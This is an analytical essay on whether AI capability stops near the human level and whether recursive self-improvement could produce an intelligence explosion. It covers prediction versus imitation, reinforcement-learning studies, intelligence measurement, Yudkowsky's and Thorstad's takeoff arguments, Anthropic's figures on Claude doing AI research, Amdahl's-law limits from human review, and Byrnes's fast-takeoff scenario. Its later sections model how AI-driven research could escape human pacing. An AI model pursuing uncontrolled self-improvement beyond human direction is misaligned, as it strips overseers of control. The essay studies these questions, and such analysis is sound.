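In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that learning from human text puts a ceiling on a model's ability, arguing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that sees 8,633 has to factor it to predict that 89 comes next. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, but a model that predicts their paper has to work out what they will find. People also make mistakes without trying to, and predicting exactly which mistake someone will make next requires understanding them better than they understand themselves.

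Commenters on the essay accepted its conclusion more readily than its reasoning. A model trained on a task that rewards superhuman skill won't necessarily acquire that skill, and this is also true of chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, since pretraining keeps rewarding improvement past that point, but it gives no estimate of how far models will get.

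Christiano raised a different problem in a comment on a copy of the essay. He expected such models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he thought the training objective left open whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say or by predicting it. A model that solves a problem by writing the reasoning a person would have written may inherit that person's limits. Predicting an ordinary writer's next mistake might take extraordinary skill, but the model's text would still contain the mistake.

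Experiments do show models outperforming everyone who produced their training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than any of the players in them. To study how this can happen, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and had 100 simulated experts write about it. Each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts, but a small language model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly.

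The model did better than the individual experts because they made different mistakes. If 20 of 100 experts name the right city and the other 80 scatter their guesses over dozens of cities, the right one gets the most votes. The model has to give its single most probable answer to benefit from this. When Abreu and colleagues had it choose answers at random in proportion to their probability, it was hardly better than the individual experts.

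Voting doesn't help when experts share a misconception. A model can still do well if people write more about the subjects they understand, because the good sources then outnumber the bad ones on each subject. It can also answer a question that needs one fact from a lawyer and another from a cryptographer, even if no single expert knew both.

These mechanisms could plausibly give a model more breadth and accuracy than any individual, but it is less clear that they could produce an Einstein. Most physicists before 1905 shared the assumption about time that Einstein gave up, so a majority vote among them would have kept it. Combining their knowledge might have done more, but finding general relativity took much more than joining two facts.

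### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning seems to remove the ceiling, since the checker rewards a right answer even if no person has ever written it. DeepMind's final Go program surpassed every human player without studying any human games. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also removes the ceiling for language models.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

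1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a model that nearly always fails at a problem can still solve it occasionally. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

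An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how training can have both effects.

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average success per attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | A and B, almost certainly |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | A only |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and often narrowed the range of solutions they could reach. But they found that imitating a stronger model could teach models new ways of reasoning.

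*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a model given many attempts has many chances to guess the right answer. If only answers with correct reasoning count, the paper finds that reinforcement learning helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly checked for guessing. They examined 25 of the hardest school problems that the original model solved and found correct reasoning at least once for 24 of them.

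Work from 2026 suggests that new ability does appear, but in small amounts:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning.
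- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. By that test, training mainly helps models to finish their answers and to answer reliably, and rarely extends what they can solve.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how hard the training problems are for the model. Training on problems it can already solve makes it more reliable, while problems at the edge of its ability may teach it something new. If the model never produces a right answer, the checker has nothing to reward.

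The models in these experiments had up to 32 billion parameters, and companies train larger ones for longer. On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. In the earlier example of a 100-step proof, raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent per step turns almost certain failure, even over 256 attempts, into success more than a third of the time. Training only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that had been out of reach, which matters more for forecasting what machines will do.

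If models had met a ceiling, their progress should have slowed as they approached it. In the 2025 discussion, a participant replied to the imitation argument that growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed, and had if anything sped up after developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, fits this account, reporting that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from giving models more computing power when they answer. Gains from larger pretraining runs may have slowed just as these other methods took over.

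The critic answered that his point was different. He meant that a single training run takes a model from random numbers to roughly human level, while each step beyond that takes new research by people. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people also took years to work out how to do that single run. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check the result. In a postscript, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* exempts mathematics, and perhaps coding, from its proposed ceiling for this reason, and suggests that superhuman mathematicians might arrive long before superhuman scientists. Steady progress in software therefore doesn't test the argument in the fields where a ceiling is most likely.

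### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant thought Yudkowsky's line might be right. He argued that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that an enormous amount of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Language models have been crossing the human range by accumulating knowledge, which raises performance more slowly than greater intelligence would. A tiny change in a human brain could still make the difference between the village idiot and Einstein.

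The evidence for this view is that language models need far more text than children do. *Baby Scale* (2026) puts a child's early experience at 10 million to 100 million words and a modern model's training data at 1 trillion to 10 trillion. A child who heard five thousand words a day would need about three million years to hear as many words as there are tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the gap between a 13-year-old and a model at three or four orders of magnitude.

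*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how the vocabularies of children and language models grow as they receive more language. Children's word learning speeds up, but the models' doesn't, even when researchers train them on speech addressed to children.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. By that definition, a model that needs ten thousand times as much text as a person to learn a language could be less intelligent than the person while knowing far more. *Reading Without a Reader* treats this gap as a difference in kind, but cautions that comparing word counts is only illustrative, because children also see, touch and move. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* estimates that the other senses could easily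 add a hundred times as much input as speech and text.

People also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts with random numbers. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on much data, but it could have passed on a very good way of learning.

One of the two main replies from the models' defenders is that language models are much smaller than brains, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, over 5,000 times as many as Olmo 3 has parameters (though a synapse and a parameter are not equivalent). Game-playing programs are smaller still, and their makers have had little reason to limit the data they use, because a program can play itself millions of times for very little money. The experiments that train models on about as much data as a child gets mostly use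 small models, so they don't show whether a brain-sized one would still learn slowly.

The other reply is that intelligence may not be separable from knowledge, because much of what looks like raw problem-solving could be knowledge of how to solve problems. A participant who took this view pointed out that human infants differ from chimpanzees most clearly in how readily they copy others, and that Nobel laureates sometimes hold foolish opinions outside their own field. If brilliance were a general ability, it should carry over better to other fields.

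Olmo's test scores suggest that factual knowledge, at least, isn't driving recent progress. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, also had a 32-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Olmo 2 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.6% | 80.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| PopQA (factual questions, many of them obscure) | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The newer model knew slightly fewer obscure facts but was far better at mathematics and logic. It had probably learned a lot about methods, so someone who counts methods as knowledge can still say that knowledge explains the improvement. But that makes the claim hard to test, because a person who learns to reason better has also acquired methods.

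The dispute affects some forecasts more than others. An employer deciding whether to replace a mathematician with a language model cares about what the model can do, regardless of how much text it was trained on. But someone forecasting how quickly a different kind of AI would cross the human range needs to know whether the pace of language models is typical of minds in general or the result of an inefficient training method. If the critics are right, the years that language models have spent in the human range are poor evidence of how quickly a future system that learns as fast as a child would cross it.

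### Language and thought

According to Landymore, Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, so ever better models of language won't produce intelligence. Brain scans show that mathematical and linguistic problems activate different regions. People who have lost their language can often still do mathematics, follow non-verbal instructions and understand what others feel. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024).

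The evidence shows that a brain can think without language, but Riley's argument also depends on the claim that a machine can't learn to think from language. Text is full of proofs, plans and arguments, and a model that predicts them well may have to reproduce some of the thinking behind them. Training now also rewards models for solving problems, not only for sounding like people. Riley expects such systems only to remix what people have written. The mathematics results are hard to reconcile with that, but his argument may hold for knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how to move through a crowded room. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, favours training on physical data for a similar reason.

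Other researchers have compared language models with brains directly. They record brain activity while people read sentences, run the same sentences through a model, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal values. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). In some datasets, the best models predicted brain activity nearly as well as measurement noise allowed. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

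Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests can be too easy. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. When researchers split neighbouring recordings between the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it, a formula that used only timing predicted brain activity better than formulas that used language models.

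*From Language to Cognition* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, tracked language models through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas rose mainly with their command of grammar. It was less closely tied to their reasoning and knowledge of the world, which kept improving. This fits Riley's distinction, since the resemblance is to the part of the brain that handles language. It also means a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more like a brain, so resemblance to a brain is a poor way to place a model between the village idiot and Einstein.

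### One line for people and machines

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking intelligence on a single line at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless goals and environments, and someone good at one combination may be hopeless at another. A single score would require choosing which kinds of task to include and how much each counts. Any such choice would be arbitrary, and an equally reasonable one could give a very different result.

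Invented scores for three models and a person on two tests illustrate the problem.

| | Mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 20 |
| Person | 30 | 95 |

If both tests count equally, the person averages 62.5 and beats Model 3, which averages 50. If mathematics counts for four fifths of the total, Model 3 leads 68 to 43. The scores don't determine which weighting is right.

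Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, and never to become humanlike overall. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that anyone who expects machines to act just like humans before surpassing them might be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example of strangeness is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but a program mislabels it. Critics take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as badly, and nobody concludes that people lack general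 intelligence.

Real models have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that write code and answer expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors during long tasks. They also do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, so newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses.

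The main evidence on the other side comes from factor analysis, the statistical method behind the idea of general intelligence in people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying factor can account for much of the variation. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variation in models' scores.
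- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests and found that one factor explained 75 percent.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90 percent for 19 models on five tests.

The studies don't fully agree. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a coding test barely correlated with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a general factor but also, after allowing for it, a negative link between a test of common sense and one of truthfulness. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75 percent partly as a sign that popular tests measure much the same thing,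 and offers a new set of more basic tests.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) cautions that the analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive. A newer model has usually been trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, all of which would raise its scores on most tests. A common factor in the scores could therefore reflect how much developers had invested in each model.

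Even a perfect common factor among models would not show where people belong on the scale. In the table of invented scores, both test scores rise together from Model 1 to Model 3, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. The person doesn't fit this pattern, scoring below Model 1 in mathematics but far above Model 3 in counting. The models can sensibly be ranked on a single line, but no point on that line corresponds to the person, or to the village idiot or Einstein.

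This objection undermines any single date for crossing the human range, but it does much less to undermine the idea that machines could surpass people. A machine that beat every person at every task would rank first however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen while machines and brains work so differently. But Good's feedback loop only requires machines to excel at designing machines, which they could do even if they still miscounted the objects in a photograph.

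## Routes to an intelligence explosion that do not use brain emulation

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion requires only machines that are better than people at designing machines. It would be unaffected if nobody ever emulated a brain and the similarity of human brains were no guide to engineering.

Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, and he called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make". But his argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so how widely people vary in ability would matter only for that skill.

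Good also wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which goes further than his premises. They imply that the machine could design a better one, but they don't establish how much better or how soon. If the second machine took ten years and was 1 percent better, the third took twenty years and was half a percent better, and the pattern continued, machines would improve forever without an explosion. Chalmers tried to close this gap with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the dispute is about whether this thesis is true.

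### How much harder each breakthrough gets

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* fits endless breakthroughs into 90 days by making each wait a tenth shorter than the last. If each breakthrough also needs a fraction *g* more work than the one before, each wait is

0.9 × (1 + *g*)

times as long as the one before. With 12 percent more work, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008. Each wait is then slightly longer than the last, and the process slows down.

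| Extra work per breakthrough | Multiplier for each wait | Time for 100 breakthroughs | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 90 days | 90 days |
| 5% | 0.945 | 163 days | 164 days |
| 10% | 0.99 | 19 months | 2.5 years |
| 12% | 1.008 | 3.8 years | Never happens |
| 20% | 1.08 | 677 years | Never happens |

In every row, the machine thinks about 38,000 times faster after 100 breakthroughs than it did at the start. Infinite growth in a finite time becomes impossible somewhere between 10 and 12 percent. That boundary is important mathematically, but it would hardly matter to people living through the change. At 12 percent, the machine's speed still doubles about every two months at first, and about every four months by the hundredth breakthrough. Change could therefore be rapid even if returns fall too fast for a true explosion. At 20 percent, change would be gradual,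 since the hundredth breakthrough alone would take 50 years.

Returns can also shrink fast enough to limit the total improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh imagines a machine whose every improvement is half as large as the one before. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, it never passes 200, no matter how many improvements it makes or how quickly.

### The dispute over returns

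In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

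Yudkowsky's uranium example illustrates the difference between the strength of a feedback loop and the delay in it, though he said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. An AI that improves by designing better chips has to wait for a factory to make them, while one that improves by rewriting its own software may wait only hours.

He described three possible futures:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort. If output rises with the logarithm of effort, going from ten von Neumanns to ten million raises it only sevenfold, and building so many is not worth the cost.
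- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up over a period that gives people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** One system improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, long before anyone has to build a new factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the last of these. One reason was that human evolution had not needed ten times as long for each new stage, though he called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Another was that people have never been able to use the gains from science to improve their own brains. Farming and computers made people richer but did not speed up their neurons, while an AI could use its gains to make its mind larger or faster.

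The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the assumptions about growth. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Most proponents envision faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

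Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, lasted from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He adds that cleverer researchers cannot escape this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

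Alexander's sum can be redone with the chip figures. Forty-three years contain about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. If each doubling also made the researchers think twice as fast, each wait would be 1.14 ÷ 2 = 0.57 times as long as the one before. Starting from two years, the waits would add up to about four years and eight months, compared with four years if research had not become harder. The productivity decline Thorstad documents would delay this explosion by only eight months. To show that the explosion would not happen, he needs one of his other objections, either that something in the loop will not speed up or that faster chips do not make researchers proportionately better.

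He has evidence for the second of these. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The game results depend on the units, however, because linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the ratio of two players' expected scores. Walsh notes more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad asks believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure that grows exponentially. The time horizons of language models are one candidate, although they measure task length, not intelligence.

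Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by noting that Alan Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without inventing a computer. If he is right, a machine's place between the village idiot and Einstein is a poor guide to whether it can start a feedback loop.

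Bostrom's case has a similar weakness. He treats the rate of progress in AI as the effort going into it divided by AI's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom justified his claim that recalcitrance falls rapidly by supposing that the power of AI systems had doubled every 18 months. Thorstad replies that fifty years of hardware gains brought diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

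Extrapolating from past trends can predict too little growth or too much. Alexander defends extrapolation by noting that the world economy took a thousand years to double after AD 1, then five hundred, then three hundred, and now takes about ten, a rate that somebody in the Middle Ages would have found absurd. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model in which world population grew ever faster and became infinite by 2026, whereas actual population growth slowed.

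Thorstad's conclusion is about growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing productivity may not seriously hinder going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Nobody knows whether the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is larger than that.

### Language models doing AI research

Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself, and that people had worked hard for every advance in its algorithms. Language models have since begun to do some of that work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures on how much of the company's work its model Claude was doing.

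| What Anthropic measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of code added to the company's codebase, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code per engineer | Lines added per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Output per researcher | Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times as much as without AI |
| Success on open-ended coding | Claude's own judgment of work sessions, May 2026 | 76% |
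| Choice of next research step | Claude's judgment of 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour | Model's choice better in 64% |
| Speeding up training code | Timed runs that had to pass fixed checks, April 2026 | About 52 times faster |

Most of these figures don't measure how fast AI is improving. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true benefit to the staff it polled was probably somewhat below fourfold. It chose the 129 cases because the researcher's decision had left room for improvement, so they don't show that Claude has better judgment in general. Only the training-code test has an objective score. On that test, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

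Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

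Another test of speeding up training code had a much less impressive result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent gain in speed, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR called the estimate very uncertain.

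METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from the 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the same money spent on human labor would yield about four percentage points of improvement.

A likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's test started with code that had plenty of room for improvement, while contestants had already put years' worth of work into the speedrun. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it saves a great deal of work at first and then runs out of apples it can reach. It would set off a feedback loop only if picking apples also made it taller. A 52-fold gain on fresh code is impressive, but it doesn't show that the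 agent's improvements make it better at finding more.

Later figures cover a wider range of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. More than 90 percent of the work was at least at the next level down, where AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. Both the Mint article and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

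This index measures how much of the research machines do, not how quickly the research produces better models. A company could hand a quarter of its research to machines and make progress at the same rate if that quarter mattered least. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence of faster progress. But an explosion requires the next doubling of speed to come sooner, and nobody can tell from one doubling whether it will.

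*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, examines whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Two of them summarised it in a research note for METR (2026). The economists avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any such feedback and others only for fully autonomous progress. The most uncertain quantity in their model is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which corresponds roughly to the multiplier in Alexander's calculation. Their estimates are rough and preliminary, and they conclude that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to publish more data.

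### Human work as the slow step

The people who remain in the loop limit how fast it can go. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making 80 percent of the work ten times faster gives 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Making that 80 percent instantaneous gives only 5, because people still have to do the rest at their usual pace.

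Anthropic already has this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so the company has Claude review code too. In a test on old changes, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website, leaving most of them for others to find.

Amdahl's law also provides an answer to Walsh, who sees no reason for the human level to be a tipping point. Some people argue that it is one because only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh calls this circular, because it assumes that humans can design a machine good enough to start an explosion. But human-level ability at every step of AI research could matter even if human intelligence is nothing special. If machines do 90 percent of the work instantly, the project goes at most 10 times faster. At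 99 percent the limit is 100 times, and at 100 percent human labour no longer imposes any limit. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up the research more than automating all the earlier ones.

This tipping point depends on the machine's weakest research skill. For current models, that is probably choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in this skill, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with years between major ideas. If so, people who spend all their time setting direction could each direct much more work. Research would accelerate greatly, but the acceleration would be limited as long as people had to direct the work.

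### "Brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a sharp takeoff for almost the opposite reason. He doesn't think language models will ever carry out the most ambitious projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. In 2025, he argued that someone would eventually find a learning algorithm more like the one in the human cortex, and that a small group with little computing power could then take it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in about two years at most. This scenario is often called "brain in a box in a basement".

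Byrnes uses the brain only as evidence that a fairly simple algorithm can produce intelligence, and the box in his scenario would not contain an emulation. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start out almost untrained and learn by a broadly uniform method. The genome, with about 25,000 genes, has to specify the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. Humans also invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

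He thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. He expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, and contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters.

Byrnes attributes this speed to how a brain-like system would learn. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human text, which he thinks brings them quickly to a ceiling. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, including language. He thinks any obstacle that could stop it above the human level would have stopped it earlier, before it did anything impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go only by playing itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player was the hard part,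 and becoming far better than any human took little more effort.

On this account, machines would cross the human range quickly even without improving themselves. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI doing AI research, because the critical stage would already be over by the time a brain-like AI was good at research.

The most detailed objection in the comments came from someone who expected a slower takeoff. The commenter argued that people would first run weaker, less efficient versions of the algorithm in large data centres, and that a big cluster would train a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also argued that a simple core would not help much, because the core of a language model would fit into a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of work to reach today's models.

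Byrnes replied that existing AI might well do everything an early version could do, and do it better. The new system would attract attention only when it was nearly finished, so gradual progress could still look sudden. He also challenged believers in a slow takeoff to name what would hold the system back after it became impressive but before it became superintelligent. The commenter answered that an early system might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing that gap could take a while.

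Another commenter argued from evolution that the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps. If there were twenty such parts, engineers might find a few, build something of modest ability, and need years to find the rest. A third reader pointed out that copying is different from evolving. Inventors developed the steam engine through many cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may get no movement until the last part is in place. So even if intermediate machines are possible, as the evolutionary argument implies, engineers might not build them.

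They also disagreed about AlphaZero. The first commenter estimated from the training of a closely related program that ten times as much computing moved it two to four standard deviations up the distribution of human players. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing. The commenter expected general AI systems near the top of the human range to gain about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, covering the same 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much computing. That increase would take a long time if the system already filled the largest data centre, but if it started on one graphics card, as Byrnes expects, its owners could rent more.

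Byrnes agreed that the comparison was imperfect. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which already played fairly well, and his new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. The commenter pointed out that, by this analogy, language models would automate a good deal of human work first. A new system would then need vast computing power and a year or two to beat the best people, which would still be a fast takeoff but not one that happens in a basement.

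The assumption that a graphics card would be enough is probably the weakest part of the scenario. One reader noted that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100 chips. Byrnes could reply that an algorithm doesn't need to store a number for every synapse, but nobody knows whether that is true because nobody has built the algorithm.

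Language models have also done better since 2025 than he expected. He thought they would remain research tools, like programming software and search engines. Anthropic's figures already show them doing more than that, even allowing for the fact that Anthropic collected the figures itself. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that could stay unsolved for a long time despite a large prize. If the proof reported in November 2026 holds, a language model helped to solve it. Neither development rules out the better algorithm that he estimated would arrive in 5 to 25 years. But they make it more likely that language models will help to find it, and that AI research will already be moving quickly when it appears.

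### Experiments and real-world feedback

A machine that needs no human help still has to test its ideas, just as an emulated mind running at high speed would. Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at Pfizer, has tried to calculate how much intelligence can help. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking one that works is

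β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one idea in ten is productive, a brilliant researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the brilliant researcher makes progress 4.8 times faster. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. In Luuk's simulations, where a physical test took a hundred times as long as a digital one, even a researcher who always made the best choice needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones.

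The limit of nine follows from the numbers Luuk chose. If the baseline researcher had β = 0.0009, the limit would rise to a thousand. The model also lets intelligence improve only the choice of experiment, but real scientists save time by inventing quicker tests or running many at once. The model still makes a convincing case that somebody who already chooses experiments well can't go much faster by choosing better if each test takes a year.

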